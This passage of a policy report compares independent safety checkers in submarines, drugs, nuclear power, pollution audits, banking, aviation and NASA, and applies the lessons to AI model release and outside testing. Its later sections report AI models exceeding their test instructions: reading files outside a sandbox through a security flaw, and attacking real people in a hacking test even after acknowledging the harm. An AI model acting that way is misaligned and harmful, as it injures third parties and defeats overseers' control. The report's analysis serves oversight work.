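The offices are less independent than this suggests. All three belong to the same command, and in 2003 the safety office was part of the directorate whose head certified submarines after major maintenance. A strictly independent checker would not depend on that directorate for its budget or promotions. Support from senior leaders seems to have made up for this. *Engineering a Safer World* reports that the requirements are upheld when programme managers complain that following them will stop the delivery of new submarines.

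### Evidence and audits

SUBSAFE certifies a submarine only on "objective quality evidence", meaning facts from observations, measurements or tests that somebody else can verify. For example, a worker completes and signs a form for each weld, and the Navy keeps the form for the life of the submarine. The programme does not accept a weld without the form, even if the weld is perfect. It also doesn't use probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely a failure is, because people usually cannot verify the estimates. A manager therefore can't get a joint accepted by arguing that it is very unlikely to leak.

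A submarine must also stay certified through repairs, so whenever workers open up a system inside the SUBSAFE boundary, they must record who authorised the job, what they did and how they tested the system afterwards. A similar rule would have required the hypothetical developer that retrained its model two days before launch to repeat its evaluations.

SUBSAFE auditors examine individual submarines and, every two years, the organisations that work on them. They also audit headquarters. A typical team has 20 to 30 people, about 80% of them from other SUBSAFE facilities. These members know how the work is done and where people might cut corners, and they can take good ideas back to their own facilities. The team must tie each finding to a clear breach of a requirement or label it an "operational improvement".

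Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. In the 40 years after SUBSAFE began, it lost only the Scorpion, which was not SUBSAFE-certified and sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. *Engineering a Safer World* reported in 2011 that no certified submarine had been lost. Submarines improved in other ways over this period, so SUBSAFE cannot account for the whole decline. But even at half the earlier rate, the Navy would have lost six or seven submarines by 2003. In 2005 the USS San Francisco hit an underwater mountain head-on. One crew member died, but the hull did not flood and the submarine returned to port under its own power.

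### How SUBSAFE lapsed

Discipline in the programme had begun to weaken by its third decade. The Navy ordered an evaluation in 1984, before any certified submarine had sunk, and the loss of Challenger in January 1986 made the work more urgent. Sullivan describes a review in 1985 and 1986 that found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success", with people starting to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy responded by extending its audits, which had covered only individual submarines, to shipyards, contractors and its own headquarters.

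The US Navy's submarine safety programme also uses training to remind staff of the loss of the Thresher. Every year, they must listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. *The US Navy's Submarine Safety Standards* (Schaffer, 2015) nevertheless lists "short memories" among the programme's challenges, along with shrinking budgets and fraud.

Fraud has been easiest at suppliers. Schaffer explains that suppliers of new material are exempt from the authorisation and audit scheme for firms that work on submarines, because the purchasing process is supposed to ensure compliance. That process has sometimes failed. Pipe distributors misread a revised commercial standard and stopped doing some of the Navy's required tests. The Navy's inspectors misread it the same way, so untested pipe went into critical systems. In another case, the distributor Bristol Alloys altered records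 to make material appear to match later orders. Someone checking a single part asked the distributor and the original mill for the same record, and the copies did not match.

A worse fraud came to light two years after Schaffer's presentation. The Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022) describes how Elaine Thomas, director of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, falsified strength and toughness test results over 32 years. The foundry's owner, Bradken, was the Navy's leading supplier of high-yield steel castings for submarines. The fraud covered more than 240 productions of steel, about half of what the foundry made for the Navy, and affected 30 submarines.

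The Daily Herald's *Feds* reports that a metallurgist whom Bradken was preparing as Thomas's replacement exposed the fraud. That may help explain why it lasted so long. Many banks make staff in sensitive jobs take uninterrupted leave so that someone else has to do their work for a while. A similar rule at the foundry might have exposed the altered records decades earlier.

Thomas told an investigator that she may have changed the results because she thought testing steel at −100°F (−73°C) was "a stupid requirement". Prosecutors found no evidence that Bradken's management knew before May 2017, so the case offers little evidence about commercial pressure. A court sentenced Thomas to 30 months in prison, and Bradken paid $10.9 million to settle civil claims. By then, the Navy had spent nearly $14 million assessing the parts and the risk to its submarines.

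The test records looked like the objective evidence SUBSAFE requires, but one person could change them before anyone outside the foundry saw them. An auditor who checked the records against the requirements would have found nothing wrong. Someone would have had to compare them with the laboratory's original results or retest the steel to detect the changes.

### Medicines

US regulations require drug companies to give a separate unit the power to stop a sale. eCFR's *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit* requires every manufacturer to have a unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs. Under eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review*, the unit must also check and approve all production records before the company releases a batch. If the unit finds an unexplained discrepancy, the company must investigate it and extend the investigation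 to other batches that may have the same problem.

The unit also approves or rejects any procedure that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. Production managers therefore can't loosen a test that a batch has failed without its approval. The AI developers that rewrote their safety commitments did not need approval from a comparable unit.

The regulation requires the unit to have authority but does not specify whom its head should report to. In 2006 guidance that is not legally binding, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says that it normally expects the quality unit to remain independent of manufacturing and that quality departments usually have equal standing with other departments. One person may do both jobs in "very limited circumstances," but the FDA then recommends that another qualified person periodically review the quality work.

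Quality staff still work for a company that loses money whenever they reject a batch. Suppose a batch worth $2 million fails a purity test. The head of quality has to tell the chief executive, who may set their pay, that the company must throw it away. Inspections make this easier because the head of quality can argue that rejecting the batch protects the company. An FDA inspector may later ask for the batch's records, and selling it could expose the company to prosecution. FDA officials choose plants for routine inspection according to risk and examine systems such as production, laboratories and quality control.

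How well the rule works is hard to measure because quality units usually reject bad batches privately, whereas a submarine sinking is public. The public record is much better on failures, and one of the largest involved Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs.

### Ranbaxy

In May 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, and the company agreed to pay $500 million in total. *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (Florence, Luce and colleagues, 2013) summarises what it admitted. Drug makers store samples and test them at intervals, such as three, six and nine months, to check that the medicine keeps its strength. Ranbaxy ran some of these tests weeks or months later than it had told the FDA, and ran others on the same day that it should have spaced out. It also stored samples awaiting tests in a refrigerator instead of the proper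 chamber. Consultants it had hired identified problems in 2003 and again in 2005.

Generic drug makers were under intense commercial pressure to file first. *Dirty medicine* (Eban, 2013) explains that the first company to challenge a patent successfully could win six months of exclusive generic sales, at up to 80% of the brand-name price. Once other generic makers entered the market, the price fell to about 5% of the brand-name price. Executives from competing companies camped in the FDA's car park to get their applications in first. Former employees told Eban that Ranbaxy saved time by testing small laboratory batches and describing them to the FDA as much larger ones.

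Other allegations go beyond the guilty plea. Dinesh Thakur, the employee who became the main whistleblower, said the company forged its own standard operating procedures. His team heard that staff had backdated one and left it overnight in a "steam room" to make the paper look old. A confidential internal report found that the company had fully and accurately tested only eight of the 163 products approved and sold in Brazil since 2000. Ranbaxy declined to give Eban interviews, and a former company official disputes parts of Thakur's account. Prosecutors charged no executives.

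Ranbaxy's quality staff had the legal power to reject drugs, but this did not help when the test data were false or managers did not want a rejection. The company's head of global quality was one of the executives who entered a court-enforced settlement in 2012, though this does not establish that the executive had done anything wrong. The settlement required Ranbaxy to set up a separate office of data reliability, hire outside experts to review its plants and withdraw applications that contained false data, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories*. In effect, the government added a check on the test data because the quality staff's decisions had depended on those data.

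The government inspections meant to back up the quality unit were also weak at foreign plants. Eban cites a government finding that regulators inspected 11% of foreign drug plants in 2009, compared with 40% of American ones. Foreign plants could get weeks of notice and a visit of less than a week, while American plants got unannounced inspections that could last six weeks.

Ranbaxy and the government agreed that the company had gained $100 million from the crimes, a fifth of what it eventually paid. By the earlier inequality, breaking the rules would have looked profitable if the company thought its chance of being caught and punished was below one in five. Managers of a plant with an 11% chance of inspection each year might well have thought so, since an inspection could also find nothing.

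The penalties came slowly too. The FDA stopped imports of 30 Ranbaxy drugs in 2008, but in November 2011 it let the company keep its exclusive first right to sell a generic version of Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, which brought in $600 million of sales in six months. The FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma* lists inspectors' reports of problems as late as December 2012, more than ten months after the settlement meant to fix such problems.

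### Nuclear power

After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, a panel set up by President Carter recommended that the nuclear industry police itself better, and the utilities formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The utilities' chief executives largely govern INPO. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes a board of 12 chief executives and two presidents from member companies.

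The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams, including staff from other utilities, to examine each nuclear plant about every two years. The teams observe the work, interview staff, review records and grade the plant. INPO doesn't publish the grades but shows them to the utilities' chief executives at a private meeting. An executive with a badly run plant has to face other chief executives who understand the problem and could suffer from it.

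Reactor owners could suffer from each other's mistakes because another serious accident might turn the public against every nuclear plant. American law also makes all reactor owners contribute to compensation if damage from one reactor exceeds its owner's insurance. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) *Hostages of Each Other*. Because owners share the harm from a rival's skipped step, they have a reason to stop each other from skipping one.

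Poor grades can also raise a utility's insurance premiums, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, takes INPO's assessments into account when it sets them. Devanney, a blogger, argues that the large utilities, not the insurers, control INPO and have little reason to welcome new competitors. On this view, INPO may also demand too much paperwork, since nobody competes with it. The complaint is plausible, but Devanney has a strong position on nuclear regulation.

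INPO cannot revoke a licence, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order a plant to shut. Rees describes how the two worked together at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which INPO had criticised privately for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the owner's board that senior management was at fault, and the company's top executives soon left. Pressure from other utilities had much more effect once the regulator had closed the plant.

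More recently, INPO gave Arkansas Nuclear One its best grade only two years after reportedly giving it a 3. IBEW, the union there, credits better relations between workers and managers. The union had an interest in saying so, and outsiders can't easily check what changed because the grades are confidential.

### What the nuclear figures can show

American reactors have become much more dependable since 1979. According to the US Energy Information Administration, they produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 88% in 2000. The average reactor had roughly seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the end of the 1990s.

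INPO probably deserves some of the credit for the improvement, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, utilities trained their operators better and owners closed some poor plants. Every American plant belonged to INPO, so there were no similar plants outside it for comparison. *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), an American Nuclear Society interview, gives most of the credit to the utilities' own teams.

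Output is also an imperfect measure of safety, because a reactor can run well while something important is corroding, as happened at Davis-Besse in Ohio. In August 2001, after other plants had found cracks in the tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel, the NRC asked the owners of plants like Davis-Besse about them. It wanted the plants most at risk to be inspected by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until it shut the plant for refuelling in the spring. NRC staff had drafted an order to shut it sooner, but the agency accepted a compromise date of 16 February 2002.

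In March, workers repairing the tubes found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the reactor's lid. The acid had gone through roughly six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick to hold back the pressurised water. If the lining had burst, the plant would have had to rely on its emergency cooling systems.

Neither INPO's visits nor the NRC's inspections had found the hole. The NRC's own inspector general concluded that the agency had let Davis-Besse keep running largely to limit FirstEnergy's financial losses. In 2006 the company admitted that employees had given the NRC false information about earlier inspections, and agreed to pay $28 million. The plant stayed shut for two years, which cost FirstEnergy far more than an earlier inspection would have.

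### Which controls survived competition

Drug makers offer the clearest evidence that a legal right of refusal can last in a competitive market. Every company that sells medicines in the United States must maintain a quality unit with this right, so maintaining one does not put a company at a disadvantage. But if regulators inspect some companies much less than others, as they did with foreign plants, those companies gain an advantage.

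When nuclear utilities founded INPO, most were monopolies in their own areas and could usually pass approved costs on to their customers, so they lost little by helping each other. From the late 1990s, several states opened their electricity markets, and utilities sold or transferred many reactors to companies that had to compete. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compared reactors before and after the change and found no sign that safety got worse, and some measures improved. The companies earned nothing from a reactor while it was shut, so they had a reason to prevent faults that caused shutdowns, but also a reason to put off inspections that required them.

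The Navy doesn't compete for customers, but its programme managers still have deadlines and budgets. Schaffer lists great cost and schedule pressure among the reasons the Navy invests so much in checking compliance. Most of the people who build its submarines work for private contractors, and *Engineering a Safer World* argues that most of SUBSAFE's methods could work in private industry. But those contractors have to follow the rules because the Navy, their customer, insists on them. An AI company's customers may care more about getting a new model early.

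All three systems separate the person who wants to proceed from an approver who can object, and back the approver's objection with a government body that has real power. Bradken, Ranbaxy and Davis-Besse show that this is not enough if the approver sees only what the people seeking approval choose to provide. None of those failures began with an approver who had accurate evidence and was afraid to refuse. Approvers therefore need access to original records and samples, and sometimes the right to repeat a test.

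### Can such reliability last?

Researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether organisations can run dangerous technology for decades without a disaster. Leveson and Dulac (2009) contrast two prominent schools in sociology with an approach from engineering.

One school grew out of research at the University of California, Berkeley, by Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others. They observed aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity operations, and called these high-reliability organisations because they had fewer serious accidents than the danger of their work would suggest. Staff trained constantly, checked each other's work and looked for small signs of trouble. On a carrier, authority could pass to whoever knew most about a problem, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. In one well-known story, a sailor admitted losing a tool on the flight deck.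 The ship sent its aircraft to land elsewhere while the crew searched, and the sailor received a commendation the next day.

Charles Perrow was much more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however well people run them. Their parts can affect each other in unexpected ways and there is little slack, so one failure leads to the next before anybody understands what is happening. Extra safeguards may not help because they add parts that can fail or interact. The Thresher's last minutes fit this description well. A leak led to an electrical fault, the fault shut down the reactor, and ice then disabled the emergency system.

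Scott Sagan tested both views against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He had expected the record to support the optimists, but found many close calls. One night during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the wrong alarm, which sent pilots running to fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

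Sagan also thought organisations learn less from close calls than they should, because people who report them may get the blame. La Porte and Rochlin replied in 1994 that they had been describing how some unusual organisations worked, without promising that these would never fail. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether a long period without accidents reflects good practice or luck that hides a growing problem.

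SUBSAFE's record is long enough that luck is unlikely to explain it, so Perrow's pessimism looks too strong for a hazard that engineers understand and can isolate. However, the complacency of the 1980s and the 32 years of false steel tests both support Sagan's doubts about what organisations know about themselves. The Navy recovered from its complacency because it looked for problems after two decades of success. An organisation under more pressure to save money might have cut its audits instead.

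### Would these arrangements work for AI?

The speed of change in AI is not a sufficient reason to reject fixed rules. The Navy changed its submarine safety criterion 37 times in the criterion's first 11 years, or about once every three and a half months. It later wrote new requirements for submarines steered by computer. The rules stayed binding because programme managers could not change them alone. An AI developer could revise its tests just as often, as long as someone with no stake in the release approved the changes.

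Checks that take time are harder to fit into fast development. Building a submarine takes about five years, so auditors can examine the work as it proceeds. An AI developer may have only a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so it would have to collect much of the evidence during development, while staff are still deciding what the model will be.

A lack of agreed standards is a bigger obstacle. A drug laboratory can compare a tablet with a written specification, and an inspector can test whether a joint holds pressure. Suppose an AI tester finds that a model deceives users in 2% of difficult cases. The result may be repeatable, but there is no generally accepted limit to compare it with, and the model might behave differently outside the test. An approver would have to rely on the kind of judgement that SUBSAFE tries to keep out of certification.

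A narrow programme could still cover things people can verify. For example, an approver could check that the company is releasing the version it tested and that its monitoring is switched on. These checks would have caught some of the failures already described. They would not establish that the model is safe, but a company might be tempted to advertise them as if they did.

AI companies would also find it harder to copy INPO. They compete for the same customers, so one company's setback can help another. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Executives may be reluctant to share their worst safety problems with competitors who could use them to win business. AI companies also don't have to help pay for each other's accidents, as reactor owners do.

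Even INPO now has trouble recruiting new companies. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reported in April that several nuclear startups were reluctant to join. In July, TerraPower became the first advanced reactor developer to join (*TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, Nuclear News, 2026). The established utilities joined after an accident frightened all of them. Newer companies may see mainly the cost, which could also be a problem in AI, where many companies are new.

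Government backing would help. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that when a US commission considered a similar body for offshore oil drilling that year, the commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said the body should supplement strong federal regulation. But a government can most easily regulate companies on its own territory, and some rivals of the leading AI developers are abroad.

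Nuclear operators cooperate on safety across borders, partly through a world association they formed after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. The US Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) also works with the Koeberg plant in South Africa. Countries could cooperate because a badly run reactor abroad did not take customers from a well-run American one, whereas American AI companies can lose customers to foreign models.

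The FDA has more power over foreign rivals because it can stop their products at the border. A government could similarly require foreign AI companies to keep test records and admit inspectors before they sell to its citizens. This would affect companies that want paying customers, but it would do much less about a model anyone can download for free.

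## How do independent checkers lose their independence?

Checkers tend to lose their independence when the people whose work they check also choose them, pay them or decide what they can see. The best evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers changed who hired and paid pollution auditors and then tested how truthful the auditors' reports were.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

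Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Most of these plants choose and pay a private audit firm, whose staff visit three times a year to measure pollution, then send their report to the plant and the state regulator. The system had safeguards on paper, since no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and the regulator could strike off auditors whose reports were inaccurate.

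*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards had achieved very little. Plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors had presumably not taken them. When a technical agency repeated the measurements, it found that 29% of audits had falsely reported a reading within the legal limit, often just below it. According to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the standard for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when 59% actually did.

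The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to hire a private auditor. The researchers randomly chose half of them for a new system with four changes:

1. Each plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. A technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors knew that each reading had a 20% chance of a repeat check.
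4. From the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much plants normally differ), and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The regulator punished those plants most severely, so they had the most to lose from an honest report.

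Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more truthfully at the plants in the new system, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest people.

Every plant got either all four changes or none, so the experiment can't show which ones were responsible for the effect. There are good arguments for each. A plant that has been assigned an auditor cannot dismiss that person for an unwelcome result. A better-paid auditor has more to lose by being struck off. Repeat checks make lying risky, because an auditor who invents ten readings has about an 89% chance of having at least one checked. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year, but they did not assign that pay at random. A company that copied only the central fund would therefore be guessing that payment from the fund mattered more than the checks.

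The researchers warn that the results may not apply to other industries. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant, and anyone with the right equipment could remeasure its emissions.

### Risk managers at American banks

Many checkers work inside the company they check. Banks employ risk managers to restrain traders and executives, who can earn large bonuses from bets that usually pay off but occasionally cause huge losses. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) examines whether banks with powerful risk managers fared better in the financial crisis.

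One study used annual reports and other filings to score the strength and independence of risk management at 72 large American banking groups, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was a senior executive with high pay relative to the chief executive's, and an experienced, active board committee oversaw risk management.

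Banks with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans and higher profits relative to their assets in 2007 and 2008. They also had lower "tail risk", measured as the average fall in a bank's shares on its worst 5% of trading days. In an earlier draft, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) found that high-scoring banks had held fewer of the private mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis.

A cautious bank might both avoid risky mortgages and appoint a powerful risk manager. In that case, giving a reckless bank the same kind of risk manager might change nothing. Some evidence supports this explanation. Banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management than other banks for the next decade, and they did not strengthen it any faster. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is hard to change, even after a painful loss.

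Ellul and Yerramilli tried to separate the two explanations by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any caution that stays constant. Banks still had lower tail risk in the years after their scores rose. But a bank's attitude can change, and after a bad year it may both cut its risks and promote its risk manager. Further statistical tests suggested that such changes could not account for the whole result. Ellul and Yerramilli believe both explanations are partly true and very difficult to tell apart.

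Shareholders do not seem to have valued strong risk managers until the crisis. In ordinary years, banks with strong risk managers had no better stock returns than other banks. An executive who weakened the risk manager in a good year could therefore expect few complaints from investors.

### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough staff to check every part of every new aircraft, so it lets employees of some manufacturers do much of the checking. These employees inspect designs and finished aircraft and can approve them with the FAA's authority, but the manufacturer still pays them.

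The FAA used to appoint individual Boeing employees to check designs on its behalf, and they reported to it directly. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, the FAA instead authorised a unit within the company, and Boeing chose and managed the unit's members. An engineer in the unit might have to tell a colleague, on the FAA's behalf, that a design broke the rules, while a Boeing manager decided that engineer's next pay rise.

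Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after a faulty sensor on each caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The House Transportation Committee's report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), cites a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees who did certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. Of those who replied, 39% had perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A separate review by aviation authorities from several countries also found signs of such pressure.

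The committee found that some unit members knew about a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault. Boeing considered a response that slow potentially catastrophic. The committee found no record that anyone told the FAA.

Besides the weakness of delegation, the committee found cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own engineers, who were on the government's payroll, and sided with Boeing. More independent employees might have spoken up, but a checker's independence is of limited use if the checker's boss is anxious to please the company.

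In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA a say in who joins the manufacturers' units that do certification work on its behalf, and made it illegal for supervisors to interfere with members' work. Boeing also reorganised its unit. In February 2024 an expert panel appointed under the same law found that the reorganisation had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through members' pay or layoff ranking.

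On 12 September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024, most of them concerning quality control. The FAA also alleged that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed one of its members to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, even though the member had already decided that the aircraft did not meet the standards. Boeing had 30 days to respond and said it was reviewing the proposal.

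The unit member's finding is encouraging because somebody identified the problem despite the pressure. The proposed fine is less encouraging. The FAA said it had sought the maximum the law allowed, but Boeing's 2024 revenue was $66.5 billion, or about $3.1 million every 25 minutes. Boeing had more to fear from the FAA's control over production. After a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the agency limited production of the aircraft to 38 a month.

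The FAA has kept the delegation in place, renewing Boeing's authority for three years from June 2025. It had taken back the final safety approval of each new 737 MAX in 2019, and of each 787 in 2022. Two weeks after proposing the fine, it announced that Boeing's unit would again issue some of these approvals, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. The FAA said this would free its inspectors to watch production more closely. The arrangement also lets the FAA compare the two sets of decisions. If Boeing's unit found far fewer faults than FAA inspectors did, the agency would have reason to suspect pressure on the unit.

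### NASA's safety offices before Columbia

NASA had no shareholders, but its safety staff were similarly dependent on the programmes they checked. On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven people on board. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had fallen from the fuel tank and damaged the left wing. Engineers asked for images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them.

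The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report (2003) found that NASA's safety organisation depended on the shuttle programme for funding and could not carry out detailed analyses of its own. Safety staff attended the meetings about the foam strike but contributed very little. To object, they would have had to win an argument against people who had far more data and also paid for their work. The board concluded that pressure over costs and schedules could easily influence such an organisation without anybody intending it.

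The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for costs or schedules. The authority would set technical requirements and decide on every waiver, as a similar office does in the Navy's submarine programme. Shuttle managers could no longer waive rules for themselves, as they had with Challenger's seals. The board also wanted headquarters to control and fund the shuttle's safety staff.

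NASA adopted the idea in a different form. It first gave individual engineers warrants to decide technical questions in their fields. Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator in 2005, replaced the warrants with a system run through the agency's field centres. NASA still has separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, and the programmes they check do not fund them. But the centres that employ many of the people in these roles also want to win work from those programmes, so some dependence may remain.

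In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because they worried that more foam might come off the tank. NASA Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them, arguing partly that a delay would put later flights under more schedule pressure. The two officials did not fight the decision, because the crew could have sheltered in the International Space Station if the shuttle had been damaged. Discovery flew safely in July.

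The checkers were able to object, and everybody knew that they had, which was a clear improvement on 2003. But someone who was also responsible for the schedule still made the final decision, so the checkers had no authority to stop the flight. The flight was safe, but that is only weak evidence of who was right.

### Outside testers of AI models

An AI developer can let outsiders test a model before its release. Their independence depends on who pays them, who gives them access, how long they have and who may publish the results.

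A firm that a developer hires is in roughly the same position as Gujarat's auditors under the old system. Some testers avoid this. METR refused the developer's money when it investigated the Hugging Face incident, and the UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government. But testers also need models to test, and usually only the developer can supply them before release. Access can therefore influence testers the way a fee can, as METR's concern about future invitations showed.

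Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. METR, an outside tester, had access to the model for ten business days to examine whether it could automate AI research. METR could see the model's reasoning and ran three tests of its own, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

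METR concluded that the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic correctly described this as consistent with its own assessment, but the two assessments relied on much of the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. METR also stated that it was not trying to verify whether the model had crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policies. A reader who saw only METR's name in the document might assume that METR had checked this.

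METR still exercised some independent judgement. It suspected that Anthropic's staff had overestimated how much an earlier model increased their productivity, and Anthropic published that suspicion. Another outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 use a security flaw to read files outside its test environment. Anthropic reported that too, but rated the incident as low severity.

METR's findings appeared inside Anthropic's document, but the UK institute has a stronger position because it can publish under its own name. On 4 August 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond its instructions in a hacking test the previous month. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that this happened in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute's report embarrassed the institute as well as Anthropic, because the institute had contributed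 to the incident by deliberately giving the model internet access.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up in October, reported that the model had attempted an attack on people who had nothing to do with the test. In simulations, the model often attacked even where it said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. The investigation found similar behaviour in other companies' models.

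None of Gujarat's four changes is standard practice in AI testing. Developers choose their own testers, no central fund pays the testers, and nobody routinely repeats their work or rewards them for accuracy. Random assignment would be difficult because few organisations have the necessary skills. Repeat checks look more practical. A second team could rerun a small sample of the first team's tests if the developer gave it the same model version and access. More truthful reports would still have less effect than in Gujarat if nobody had the power to act on them.

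### Mythos 5.1 and the UK institute

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, it had not given the UK AI Security Institute the model to test. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic had never before bypassed the institute in this way. Only vetted organisations could use Mythos 5.1, while Fable 5.1, the same model with stronger filters, went on general release. The institute could presumably have used Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but the model's filters are designed to block much of what a hacking test needs to measure.

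Anthropic said in its launch announcement that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that the company had not explained why the institute was excluded. The restriction to American organisations does not fully explain the exclusion, because the institute had been able to test Mythos 5 under a similar restriction, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

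A fuller explanation emerged later that month. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report. Anthropic declined to comment, but appeared to have complied. An American official said this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with the institute's testing of OpenAI's Astra around the time of the model's release in early September.

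The request probably explains a good deal. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) reports that it also covered the models both companies launched on 22 September. Two other explanations are possible for Mythos 5.1. According to eWeek, Anthropic had paused some outside hacking tests after the July incident while it improved their security. It might also have wanted to avoid a tester that had just published unfavourable results. The timing raises that suspicion, but there is no direct evidence for it. In October Anthropic published its own assessment of the incident alongside the institute's, which would be surprising if it were trying to shut out a critic.

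There is no evidence that a launch date or lost sales influenced the decision either, so the case shows that a tester can easily lose access, but not that commercial pressure was the cause. British taxpayers funded the institute and it could publish what it liked, but it could not examine a model that Anthropic or the US government wanted to withhold.

Its absence mattered because Anthropic claimed to have improved the behaviour that the institute had exposed. eWeek reports that in Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the test did not predict the model's real-world behaviour. An outside team with its own version of the test could have checked before the release whether the improvement was genuine.

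The White House has since reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report cited on 12 October in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the same day that the institute would keep its early access to new models, according to Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026). Developers had always given that access voluntarily, and a British minister's promise does not oblige American companies to continue it.

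## What can a company do to bind itself?

A company can block most forms of bypass by redesigning its release procedure, and few of the changes need new technology. It is harder to stop the people who adopted the changes from removing them later.

### The five-step release, redesigned

A stricter version of the invented release could keep its five steps but change the conditions around them:

1. Run the evaluations on a frozen model. Software computes a fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files, and attaches it to every result.
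2. Rate the risk outside the product team. The analyst reports to the head of safety, and nobody can edit the rating once it is on record.
3. Test the safeguards for ten full working days. The days start when the specialists receive the frozen model, and the company announces a launch date only after they end.
4. Write a recommendation with the raw results attached. Any tester can add an objection that the release manager cannot delete.
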